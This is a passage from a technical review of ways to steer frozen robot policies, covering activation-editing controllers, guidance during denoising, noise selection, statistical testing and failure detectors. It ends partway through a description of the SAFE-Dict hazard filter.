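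| Reinforcement learning | 78.7 cm | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback preserves task success while still steering effectively. The success rates support the claim about task success, but on average there was almost no steering effect, so there was little that could have reduced success. A weak fixed edit (α = 5) did about as well as PID on every measure. The learned controller's success rate in the speed test is somewhat higher than chance would easily explain, probably because its reward included success on that task.

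Their example of the benefit is a robot putting a mug in a microwave. Strong fixed steering lifts the mug so high that it hits the top of the microwave, while the learned controller reduces the steering as the mug goes in. But in the height results for this task, the unsteered policy, the best fixed strength and both controllers all succeeded in 50% of rollouts, with average heights within a centimetre of one another.

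The controller's settings may explain why so little changed. Both targets lie beyond anything the unsteered robot did, so the error never disappears and the integral term keeps adding to the edit. If the speed error is in centimetres per second, it is typically about 16, and the proportional term alone comes to 64. The edit would then stay at its cap of 20 for most of the rollout, and a fixed edit of 20 almost always made the robot fail. If the error is in metres per second, the proportional term is only 0.64. The results look much more like the effect of a very weak edit, unless the fixed and feedback tests used different neurons. It is also unclear why giving "up" and "down" neurons the same value should raise the hand.

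The evidence for the method is stronger on the tasks based on BridgeData V2, where the learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and success from 40% to 48.9%. PID reached 18.9 centimetres per second with 45.8% success. The fixed α of 20 made the robot even faster but much less successful. Feedback clearly improved on that setting, but Babu and colleagues report no results for a weaker fixed edit on these tasks, so a well-chosen constant might have done the same.

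### Feedback from the current activation

A controller can also respond to new observations without measuring the robot's movement, because each new image changes the activations. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* uses this to help policies handle a moved camera, a different starting position of the gripper, or noisy images. The researchers take the direction from disturbed to undisturbed activations and set a target strength along it. Whenever the policy runs, the method measures how far the current activation is from the target and applies a correction proportional to that difference.

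A linear quadratic regulator, a standard control method, sets the size of the correction by balancing distance from a target against the effort of reaching it. The method treats the network's layers as time steps and uses a linear approximation to predict how a change at one layer affects the next. It requires paired examples and some computation but no training.

| Policy | Disturbance | Unsteered | Constant vector | Feedback |
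|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | Camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| | Gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| | Gripper | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Feedback beat the constant vector in seven of the eight comparisons, but most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gain over the unsteered policy, 41 points, came from the constant vector. Feedback was most clearly useful on LingBot-VA, whose activations did not separate disturbed from undisturbed inputs well. Under image noise, the constant vector lowered that policy's score by 21 points, and feedback avoided most of that drop. Feedback steering fades out during the rollout while the constant vector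 does not, so some of feedback's advantage may come from ending the steering early.

### A second policy that edits the first

A proportional correction needs a known target. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network to find useful edits. The base policy flies eight simulated quadrotors through a room with obstacles. Each drone runs the same network, which takes in the drone's own state and goal, the states of its two nearest neighbours and a coarse map of nearby obstacles, and outputs four rotor thrusts. This network had learned only to reach its goals without collisions.

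Das and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on an activation of 30 numbers that combines all these inputs. For each new behaviour, they selected the features whose activity correlated most consistently with relevant measurements, such as velocity. At every timestep, the second network then changes each selected feature z to

z′ = mz + c

The multiplier m lies between 0.5 and 10, and the offset c between −0.1 and 0.1. With m = 3 and c = 0.05, a feature with an activity of 0.02 rises to 0.11, and an inactive one rises to 0.05. The rest of the base policy computes the thrusts from the decoded activation. Reinforcement learning trains the second network in simulation, with a separate reward for each behaviour.

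The experiments tested three behaviours: following a prescribed velocity, flying in two square formations of four drones each, and avoiding surveillance cameras. The table gives the results for the first two, averaged over 1,000 simulated environments. "Safe" is the share of episodes without a collision, and "goal" is the share of drones that reached their goal safely.

| Method | Velocity error | Safe | Goal | Formation error | Safe | Goal |
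|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.322 m/s | 99.0% | 88.8% | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Fixed SAE direction | 0.305 m/s | 99.0% | 88.2% | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe correction | 0.294 m/s | 99.0% | 83.6% | 0.315 | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Learned change to the thrusts | 0.269 m/s | 87.7% | 0.1% | 0.247 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Learned multiplier only | 0.318 m/s | 98.8% | 86.1% | 0.276 | 99.2% | 98.9% |
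| Learned offset only | 0.129 m/s | 80.6% | 85.7% | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| Learned multiplier and offset | 0.085 m/s | 98.7% | 89.9% | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |

The full method also cut the drones' exposure to cameras by 68%, and 96.5% of episodes had no collisions. Offsets alone reduced exposure almost as much, but more than half of those episodes had a collision.

The fixed direction and the linear probe were unlikely to do well, because neither learned from a reward and a constant vector cannot follow a changing velocity. The learned change to the thrusts is a fairer comparison, since it had the same inputs, reward and amount of training as the controller that edited activations. The velocity reward contains no term for reaching the goal, and the controller that changed the thrusts almost completely lost the ability to reach it. Editing activations preserved that ability, presumably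 because the base policy's remaining layers still computed every command.

This is the strongest evidence so far that feedback steering can change what a robot does without making it worse at its original job. But it comes from a small policy trained by reinforcement learning, and Das and colleagues have not tried the method on a VLA. The second network also receives information the base policy lacks, such as the target velocity or the location of the cameras, so it is in effect a new policy that controls the drones through the base policy.

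Training that policy successfully depended on how it made its edits. When Das and colleagues let it edit all 30 numbers directly instead of selected SAE features, only 12.7% of drones reached their goal in the formation task. With two other common ways of generating the edits, none did. They also flew four small Crazyflie quadrotors in formation, running everything on board at 100 updates a second, but they show only example flights and report no success rates for the hardware.

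### Timing an edit from a feature's history

Makowski and colleagues relied on a person to decide when their navigation robot needed steering. SteerAct, by Zhou and colleagues, automates this decision using the history of one sparse feature. It needs 24 rollouts per task, labeled as successes or failures, with at least two of each. It also needs a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from several tasks.

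The method first describes how each feature's activity rises and falls. It takes three successive values, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and records only their order: lowest, highest, middle. Three values can have six orders. SteerAct counts how often each occurs, both for neighbouring values and for every second value, and adds a few summary statistics. Two rollouts can then be compared even if one robot was slower. If d(S,F) is the average distance between the descriptions of successful and failed rollouts, it chooses the feature with the largest

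2d(S,F) − d(S,S) − d(F,F)

This favours features that behave differently in successes and failures but consistently within each group. During a new rollout, SteerAct updates the chosen feature's description at every decision and goes through three steps:

1. It checks whether the history is long enough, and similar enough to the recorded rollouts, for a meaningful comparison.
2. It checks whether the history is closer to the failures than to the successes. If either check fails, it leaves the activations alone.
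3. Otherwise, it tries strengths from −10 to 10 and picks the one that should bring the feature's history closest to the successes. It then adds the feature's direction at that strength.

Zhou and colleagues tested it with π0.5 and with Fast-WAM, a policy built on a model that predicts future observations. Each simulated result covers nine tasks with 200 rollouts each, and the real-robot result covers three tasks with 30 trials each:

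| Policy | Test | Unsteered | SteerAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0, two-armed tasks | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| π0.5 | DexJoCo, robot hands | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| Fast-WAM | RoboTwin 2.0 | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| Fast-WAM | DexJoCo | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 31.1% | 52.2% |

These gains are moderate but unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier method that steers with an SAE feature reached 40.0% on the real robot, and SteerAct's lead over it could still be due to chance. These results apply to edits in π0.5's backbone. The same procedure in the action expert reached only 33.3% on the real robot.

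The timing of steering seems to matter more than its strength. On eight tasks from another benchmark, VLABench, SteerAct raised the success of π0.5 from 23.6% to 36.1%. Without the two checks, success was 22.4%, slightly below the unsteered policy, and waiting 10 or 20 decisions before steering gave about 25%. When Zhou and colleagues kept the checks on RoboTwin but fixed the strength at 1, success was 75.8%, 1.9 points below the adaptive version, a difference that could be due to chance.

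The small benefit from adapting the strength makes sense, because the description records only the order of the values. Each new value is compared with the two values just before it, and with the values two and four steps back. Only its position among these three earlier values matters, so the 41 candidate strengths can produce at most four different descriptions, apart from ties. SteerAct therefore mainly chooses whether to steer and in which direction, with little fine adjustment of the strength.

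How much the chosen feature matters is less certain. The SAE has eight features for every dimension of the activation, thousands in total, so some will separate 24 rollouts by chance. Steering a random feature with the same checks would show whether the timing alone is enough, but Zhou and colleagues do not report this test.

### What remains of the simplicity

Steering a language model with CAA requires a few hundred examples, one vector and one steering strength. A feedback method for a robot also needs a signal and rules for responding to it. Someone has to choose those rules for a system in which mistakes accumulate.

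The extra work varies widely. SteerAct uses 24 rollouts per task, fewer than the 100 that Lei and colleagues used just to choose a constant strength, but it also needs an SAE. SteerAct added about 16 milliseconds, or 8%, to each call to π0.5, and PID slowed OpenVLA by a similar proportion. A linear quadratic regulator needs no training, but users must check whether a usable direction exists for each policy and disturbance.

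A learned controller loses most of the simplicity of the original steering method. Babu and colleagues train one for every task and Das and colleagues one for every behaviour, and both need a simulator and a reward. Someone with a simulator and a reward could fine-tune the policy instead. When Das and colleagues did so for the formation task, the error fell only to 0.199, compared with 0.086 for activation editing, and the share of drones reaching their goal dropped from 99.7% to 89.0%. The argument for a learned controller is therefore that it may preserve existing skills better than fine-tuning, but one comparison on a small drone policy is weak evidence for this.

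Feedback also makes a steered robot harder to check. A constant edit creates one modified policy, which someone can test at its planned strength, but a controller can apply many strengths in many orders, and its edits influence what it responds to next. Das and colleagues say they have no guarantee of safety or stability, and their limits on m and c restrict only the activations. Action chunks also delay a controller's corrections until the next call to the policy.

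For most uses, a sensible approach is to start with a weak constant edit and then try switching it on and off, because these two steps account for much of the measured benefit. A trained controller is worth the effort only if it outperforms both at the same success rate. When the goal is speed, it should also outperform scaling the motion commands directly, a comparison that Babu and colleagues do not report.

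## Control without editing activations

Scaling the motion commands is one of several ways to change what a frozen policy does without editing its activations. Other methods discard unwanted actions, adjust an action while the policy is still generating it, or choose the random noise the policy starts from. Several of them need less access to the network than activation steering does. Very few experiments compare them with activation steering on the same task, so much of the comparison must rely on what each method requires and which goals it can express.

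### Filtering finished actions

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested two filters in simulation, with the same lifting limits as for their linear correction (at most 10 centimetres or at least 20). Clipping changes the commanded motion directly. If the limit is 10 centimetres and the hand is at 9, clipping reduces a commanded rise of 3 centimetres to 1. It performed well, as they had expected for a geometric limit. Only the minimum lift needed tuning. The arm can rise only a little in one control step, so they added a 4-centimetre margin so the upward correction would begin early enough.

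Rejection sampling draws several action chunks from different random noise and executes one that meets the limit, or the least bad one if none does. It met either limit in fewer than 10% of rollouts, even with 100 candidates. Drawing five candidates increased the median time for a call to π0.5 by 16%, and drawing 100 increased it by 583%, even though all candidates shared the backbone's computation.

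The poor result is partly explained by how failures compound over a rollout. Suppose the policy generates ten chunks while carrying an object, and each batch has an 80% chance of containing an acceptable one. If the batches are independent, all ten contain an acceptable chunk in only about 11% of rollouts (0.8¹⁰). The linear correction did much better on both limits, so it made π0.5 produce lifts that it rarely produces from random noise.

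### Writing the first action tokens

A policy that generates action tokens one at a time bases each token on the ones before it. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) use this to let a person steer π0-FAST from a keyboard. Their method, Token Steering, turns a key press such as "left" into a constant hand velocity, converts that into joint velocities, and encodes the result as tokens with the policy's tokenizer. It writes the first few of these tokens into the sequence, and the policy generates the rest.

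This is practical because FAST lists slow oscillations before fast ones, so the early tokens set the overall direction of a movement and the later ones add detail. In one test, four blocks surrounded a bowl, and the instruction did not name a block. With one token replaced, the arm took the intended block in 38% of trials, and with two or four, it did so every time. With six, the rate was 94%, but the arm took a less direct path and tended to overshoot. A constant velocity contains no oscillations, so replacing more tokens probably erases the policy's finer corrections.

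Seven people used the method on two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. The success rate rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the second, the robot had to swap two sponges using a spare plate, which is hard for π0-FAST because it has no memory of its earlier actions. The reported success rate, which gives a third of the credit for each correct sponge movement, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The unsteered policy never completed the swap.

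The study did not test the same people driving the arm with the same keys but no policy. Chan and Kao argue that such a simple controller would probably slam the drawer. This is plausible, but without the comparison it is hard to tell how much the policy contributed. The users supplied the memory and noticed the mistakes, much as the operator did in Makowski and colleagues' navigation trials.

### Guidance during denoising

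Flow-matching and diffusion policies refine an action over several steps, so an outside signal can influence it before it is finished. Guidance, which comes from image generation, adds the gradient of a score to each step. For a flow-matching policy, a guided step is

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · [u(A(τ), o) + λ∇R(A(τ))]

R scores the action chunk, ∇R is the direction that raises the score fastest, and λ sets the guidance strength. In a diffusion policy, guidance subtracts a multiple of the same gradient from the predicted noise.

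Suppose an action is a single number, and the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left (−0.8) as often as on the right (0.8). With ten steps and an ideal velocity function, a starting value of −0.1 ends at −0.8. If a score that favours the right adds a constant 0.2 to the velocity, the same starting value ends at 0.82. If every demonstrator had passed on the left, the same addition would only change the result from −0.8 to −0.78, because the policy moves the action back towards −0.8 at each step. Weak guidance can therefore change which learned movement the policy produces while hardly changing the movement itself. Stronger guidance can change the movement, but it may also make the actions jerky or incoherent.

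The hard part is finding a score that works on an unfinished action. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, train a separate dynamics model that takes the current image and an action chunk and predicts what the camera will see later. The prediction consists of features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The user supplies pictures of outcomes to seek or avoid, and the score is

R = log Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/σ) − log Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/σ)

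where dᵢ is the distance from the predicted outcome to each wanted picture, dⱼ is the distance to each unwanted one, and σ controls how much the nearest pictures dominate. The pictures can therefore show several different outcomes without cancelling one another.

Du and Song tested this in CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch, a button and coloured cubes. The diffusion policy received no instruction, so without guidance it performed the requested behaviour only about 8% of the time. Guidance raised this to 70% for the parts fixed to the desk. A policy trained to accept a picture of its goal succeeded almost every time on the same test. But when the pictures showed only the target part in the right state, with the robot and everything else in random positions, that policy succeeded less than 10% of the time, and guidance did 5.4 times as well on average. Guidance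 also helped with rare skills. The guided policy turned on the switch 40% of the time even when its training data included only 1% of the original demonstrations of that skill.

In tests on a real arm, with 20 trials per condition, a published policy that places a cup on a saucer was steered towards particular cups. It chose the requested colour in 72.5% of trials on average, and found a red cup behind a nearer grey one in 80%. The dynamics model needed 500 new demonstrations with two cups. A picture of the outcome also doesn't show how the robot should move, so a user cannot ask for the same result done slowly.

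*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a dynamics model by having a vision-language model write the score as a short program. A segmentation network and a depth camera locate important points on the objects in three dimensions. The vision-language model then divides the task into stages and writes a function for each, such as one that rewards a path ending near a cup's handle. The method uses these functions to guide a batch of candidate actions. It pushes the candidates apart at first so that they cover different movements, and later copies the ones that score well. As the score improves, the method weakens the guidance and leaves fine movements to the policy.

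On CALVIN, the method succeeded 94% of the time with the cubes and 87% with the fixed parts. Liu and colleagues report a lead over earlier steering methods of up to 31 percentage points in the text, but 15 to 25 points in a figure caption. On LIBERO-PRO, the method raised π0.5's success rate from 23.7% to 36.8%. The gain was about 30 points on the Object suite, both when the task changed and when the objects moved, but only 1 point on the Spatial suite when the objects moved. Part of the benefit may come from the vision-language model interpreting new instructions better than π0.5 does.

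The real-robot tests used 20 trials per task. On familiar tasks, average success rose from 50% to 69%. With a mug the policy had never encountered, it rose from 0% to 40%. However, grasping the correct object counted as half a success, so the robot may have completed the task in fewer than 40% of trials.

Guidance takes a lot of compute. For diffusion policies, both methods repeat each denoising step four times to keep the action stable. Liu and colleagues list latency as a limitation. In their work, larger batches of candidates improved success but took longer.

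### Choosing the starting noise

In the obstacle example, a starting value of 0.1 ends on the right without any guidance. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSRL, a method that steers a policy by choosing its starting noise. In a flow-matching policy, or a diffusion policy that adds no fresh randomness between steps, the observation and the starting noise fully determine the action. DSRL treats the frozen policy as part of the robot's environment and uses reinforcement learning to train a small second network to choose the noise. It needs no access to the policy's weights or activations, so it could work on a policy that a company offers only over the internet.

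Many starting noise values lead to the same action, and one version of DSRL exploits this. It first uses real attempts to estimate how good an action is. It then runs random noise through the frozen policy, without moving the robot, to learn which noise produces good actions. On one simulated task, this halved the number of interactions needed.

The real-robot results were:

| Policy and task | Practice episodes | Before | After |
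|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, put a cube in a bowl | about 40 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| π0, turn on a toaster | 80 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| π0, put a spoon on a plate | 65 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The first two gains are too large to be due to chance, but the third could be due to chance. In simulation, Wagenmaker and colleagues also tried two methods that corrected or re-ranked π0's finished actions, and neither improved π0 much.

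DSRL can only select from what the policy already produces. If every demonstrator had passed the obstacle on the left, every starting value would end at −0.8, and DSRL would have no alternative to select. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to predict how much a given policy can improve. The method also needs a reward and a new round of practice for each task. A reward could in principle favour low lifts or slow movements, but the researchers used it to raise task success in these experiments.

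### A bottleneck built for steering

Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, move the learned control inside the policy. Their method, ZPRL, adds a small encoder and decoder between the part of the policy that processes observations and the part that generates actions. The encoder compresses the observation features into a short vector z, usually of 8 to 32 numbers, and the decoder expands it again. They train these additions on demonstrations and freeze everything. A second network then learns from task reward to change the short vector to

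z′ = z + λΔz

where Δz is the learned change and λ limits its size. The frozen decoder and action generator turn z′ into a movement.

ZPRL is very close to activation steering, since it edits an internal vector during inference. But it edits a representation built for that purpose, while methods such as CAA edit whatever representation the policy has formed. When Yu and colleagues instead applied learned changes to the ordinary observation features, the robot learned less well, and training became less stable as the changes grew. Similarly, in Das and colleagues' work with drones, learned edits worked on selected sparse features but failed on the full activation.

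On a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, Yu and colleagues compared ZPRL with a learned correction to the finished actions. They also measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

| Policy | Success | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.3% | 10.0 m/s³ |
| Learned correction to actions | 90.7% | 32.3 m/s³ |
| ZPRL | 98.7% | 19.7 m/s³ |

Smoothing the corrected actions lowered their jerk only to about 27.5. Changing the action generator's input seems to preserve more of the policy's smoothness, though even ZPRL doubled the jerk. ZPRL and DSRL reached similar success on three simulated tasks from this benchmark. DSRL improved less than ZPRL on two tasks from another benchmark, where Yu and colleagues had chosen DSRL's settings themselves.

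On real robots, ZPRL raised average success by 33.7 percentage points over four tasks. On the hardest task, using two arms to put banknotes into a wallet, success rose from 20% to 77.5%. Each task took 3.5 to 12.5 hours of practice and 330 to 1,350 attempts, and a person had to reset the scene and judge the result for each attempt. ZPRL beat the action correction by 12.5 points on flipping an egg and 7.5 points on opening a box. Each figure comes from the last 40 attempts of a single training run, so these leads could be due to chance.

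ZPRL doesn't work with every VLA. It requires a single point where observation features enter the action generator, but the action expert in π0 draws on many layers of the backbone.

### Where activation steering has an advantage

| Method | What it needs | Where it acts | Reported running cost | Goals tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | A numerical limit | Finished commands | – | Lift height |
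| Rejection sampling | A test for each candidate | Finished action chunks | +16% for 5 candidates, +583% for 100 | Lift height |
| Token Steering | A person at the controls, action tokens | Early action tokens | – | Direction of movement |
| Guidance by Du and Song | Outcome pictures, a dynamics model | Every denoising step | Four passes per step | Outcomes, choice of object |
| Guidance by Liu and colleagues | A depth camera, a vision-language model | Every denoising step | Four passes per step for diffusion, several candidates | Spatial goals, changed tasks |
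| DSRL | A reward, 40 to 150 practice episodes | Starting noise | – | Task success |
| ZPRL | A reward, demonstrations, hundreds of attempts | Added bottleneck | – | Task success |
| Linear correction | Labelled rollouts, access to activations | Backbone | about +1% | Grasp, choice of object, lift height |

The strongest case for activation steering is still a preference that someone can recognise in a recording but cannot easily write as a limit on the robot's commands, such as taking a mug by its handle. On that task, the linear correction clearly beat prompting and may have needed very little data. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to rollouts of the unmodified policy, and the 50 mug rollouts included only seven handle grasps.

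The experiment does not show that editing activations works better than guidance, because nobody has tried both methods on the same mug. A program like those in VLS could reward a hand position near the handle and would need no labelled rollouts. Rejection sampling is also worth testing, since the unmodified π0.5 chose the glass bowl in about half of its rollouts. If each candidate independently had a 50% chance of heading for that bowl, at least one of five candidates would do so 97% of the time.

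Choosing among sampled action chunks requires a way to predict from a short chunk which bowl the robot will take. Also, once the hand is close to one bowl, all the candidates may go to that bowl. Du and Song tested sampling with five candidates, using their dynamics model to choose among them. For the randomly placed cubes, this did no better than the unsteered policy, while guidance with the same model did better.

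Low overhead is a clearer advantage of editing activations, but it depends on the method. The linear correction's 1% overhead is far below that of drawing 100 candidates. However, the COAST gate slowed π0.5 by 24%, more than drawing five candidates did in the tests by Buurmeijer and colleagues, though the two groups used different hardware. DSRL adds only a small network at run time and does most of its work beforehand, in practice on the robot.

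Activation steering has not been shown to raise task success more than choosing the noise does. DSRL taught π0 to use the toaster in 80 episodes, fewer than Lei and colleagues needed to tune a constant edit for one task, but more than SteerAct needs. These methods have not been compared on the same tasks. When a reward is available, ZPRL and Das and colleagues' work on drones provide some evidence that learned changes inside a policy work better than learned changes to its output. Both rely on a specially trained representation, so they are weak support for editing ordinary activations.

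Height limits are better enforced by clipping the robot's actions. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest combining their activation edit with an output filter that can guarantee limits on actions. A robot could use the edit to favour grasping a mug by its handle and the filter to keep its hand below a fixed height.

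## Testing and deploying a steered robot

Before anyone relies on steering, they have to show that it helps their particular robot. Published hardware tests often have only 10 to 20 attempts per condition, because someone has to reset the scene between attempts.

### How much a few trials can show

In one hardware test of COAST, which rescales activations using successful and failed rollouts, Miao and colleagues had π0.5 close a microwave door. The steered robot succeeded in 46% of 15 trials, which means 7 of them. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result. For an observed rate p over n trials, its ends are

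[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 7 successes in 15 trials, this is (0.467 + 0.128 ± 0.283) / 1.256, or about 25% to 70%. Four times as many trials at the same rate (28 of 60) would still leave a range of 35% to 59%.

Comparing a steered robot with an unsteered one is harder because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose a robot succeeds in 3 of 15 trials without steering and 7 of 15 with it. If steering had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such experiments. The steered robot would need 10 successes for the gap to be significant at the 5% level in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). At two minutes per trial, including the reset, testing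 both policies would take almost 24 hours.

Robot trials may not be independent, since they often share a setup, an operator or a long session. If someone runs all the unsteered trials in the morning and all the steered ones in the afternoon, a change in the light can look like an effect of steering. Interleaving the two conditions in random order avoids this and takes little extra work. Ideally, the person judging success shouldn't know which condition they are watching.

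Checking an ordinary 5% significance test ten times during an experiment, and stopping as soon as the result looks good, raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks, and *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces one that compares two robot policies by success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number in advance, and finds that two policies can be told apart sooner when the score measures progress through the task. But progress scores can mislead when a policy is steered. Steering with the sparse feature that made π0.5 approach the right object and then hover above it would get partial credit in every rollout.

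Each combination of layer and steering strength produces a different policy, so a search over them has to compare many policies. *AnyRank* (2026) assigns more trials to the policies that are hardest to tell apart, and limits the chance of a wrong ranking no matter when the experimenter stops. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

### Comparisons a steering study needs

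Even a large sample is of little use without the right comparisons. The experiments on robot steering so far suggest at least four:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same size, applied at the same times | Would any disturbance do this? | One of the largest increases in π0.5's lift came from a random feature |
| The preference added to the instruction | Is steering necessary? | Prompting raised π0.5's handle grasps from 14% to 46% |
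| Task success beside the steered quantity | Does the robot still work? | Strong speed steering left OpenVLA with 1.8% success |
| New rollouts after choosing the settings | Was the best setting lucky? | Choosing among 30 useless settings could make 43% success look like 66% |

An experimenter should also test both signs of the edit. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026) named sparse features after the movements they accompany, then held one feature at a time at a high value throughout a rollout. For 12 of 14 movement features on OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Edits along random directions hardly moved the arm.

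On π0.5, steering with the feature labeled as movement along the positive x axis reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The feature clearly controlled movement along that axis, but in the opposite direction to its label. Jeong and colleagues had found similar reversals with ordinary linear probes on OpenVLA-OFT, so even a good label doesn't reliably show whether to add or subtract a feature to get the intended movement.

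### Knowing when to steer

An edit that helps a failing robot may harm one that is doing well. SteerAct lost its benefit when Zhou and colleagues removed the checks that determine when it acts. Makowski and colleagues had a human operator decide when to steer in their navigation trials, and they call for more research on methods that can trigger steering during operation. Tan and colleagues steer π0 by blending its actions with those of a second policy. They do this only while a failure detector's score, computed from the action expert's activations, is above a threshold.

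Conformal prediction sets the threshold. In a simple version, someone records the highest score in each of 19 successful rollouts and uses the second highest of these as the threshold. If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. The method does not limit how often failures go undetected.

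*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe called VLA-TuG. The probe averages the backbone activations for each camera and for the instruction, then passes them to a small network that retains information from earlier steps. It outputs a failure score and a predicted failure type, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. Podolinsky and colleagues train it only on the part of a failed rollout before the mistake becomes apparent, because otherwise it might learn to recognise failures that have already happened, such as a cup on the floor.

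They measured the share of failures flagged no later than the first apparent mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A perfect probe scores 100, and a probe that alarms equally often before failures and during successes scores 20. The table compares VLA-TuG with SAFE, the detector that Tan and colleagues use:

| Policy and test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
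|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-10 | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| GR00T N1.7, real arm | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

On new tasks with the real arm, both probes barely beat the chance score of 20. An alarm just before the mistake scores the same as one five seconds earlier, so these scores don't show how much time an alarm leaves for an edit to work.

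Guaranteeing both a low false-alarm rate and timely detection is harder. On LIBERO-X, Podolinsky and colleagues asked for a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and at least 35% of failures flagged in time. The calibration found a suitable threshold in only 7 of 14 runs. In those seven runs, false alarms averaged 10.4% and timely detection 58.1% on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in five of the seven runs and the detection target in four. The real arm had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration, too few for this kind of guarantee.

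An alarm also means less on a reliable robot. More than half of GR00T's attempts on LIBERO-X failed, and at that failure rate the guarantee implies that at least 71% of alarms are real. For a robot that fails in only 10% of attempts, the same guarantee gives

(0.10 × 0.35) / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 16%

As many as five in six alarms could then switch on steering in a rollout that would have succeeded without it. At the rates measured on familiar tasks, at least 38% of alarms would be real, so up to 62% could still trigger unnecessary edits.

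Ahmed and colleagues use their named sparse features to detect failures. Their monitor, MIND, tracks which features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. On π0.5 in four simulated tasks, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts. A monitor using the full activations caught 95% of failures, with false alarms in 6% of successful rollouts. But MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, so it mostly detected failures rather than predicting them.

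On a real arm, the main version of MIND did not clearly beat chance at detecting failures. A variant chosen in advance detected 8 of 11 failures (95% Wilson interval 43% to 90%) in a task with a pot and lid, with one false alarm. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Since the operator usually intervened about two seconds after the attempt went wrong, the alarms gave little or no warning before the failure.

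Neither group has measured what happens when its detector switches on an activation edit. Ahmed and colleagues changed features only to verify what those features did, and they offer no recovery method. After an alarm from VLA-TuG, an expert model or hand-written rule pauses the policy, moves the gripper towards its target and lets the policy resume. Podolinsky and colleagues say in their abstract that this kind of steering improves task success, but they show only examples and acknowledge that they did not evaluate it.

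A detector would also have to help choose the right edit. On new tasks with the real arm, VLA-TuG identified the kind of failure 21.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Notes written from MIND's record gave the right category for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. At these accuracies, a robot might detect that something was wrong but still add the wrong vector.

*VLA-Corrector* (2026) changes the prompt after four consecutive warnings. It adds a recovery instruction for the current stage, such as approaching or grasping, and later restores the original instruction. Testing an activation edit on the same warnings would show whether the edit adds anything to prompting.

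Steering can also interfere with the failure detector. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures because it checks how far the last layer's activations lie from the fine-tuning data and whether successive action chunks agree. An edit at an earlier layer moves those activations by design, so the detector could flag steering as failure and keep steering switched on. Reading the activations before the edit avoids the direct effect, but the edit still changes what the robot sees next.

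### Dangerous instructions and dangerous movements

Some tasks are dangerous when the robot succeeds, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, try to stop these by weakening dangerous concepts in the policy's activations:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects in the training scenes. A language model writes instructions mentioning each object and rates its harmfulness, w, from 0 to 1.
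2. The policy processes these instructions. For each concept, the direction in which the last-layer activations vary most becomes one column of a dictionary D.
3. While the robot works, the method approximates each activation h by a combination of a few dictionary directions, Dz. It then computes a risk score, s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|, over the harmful concepts.
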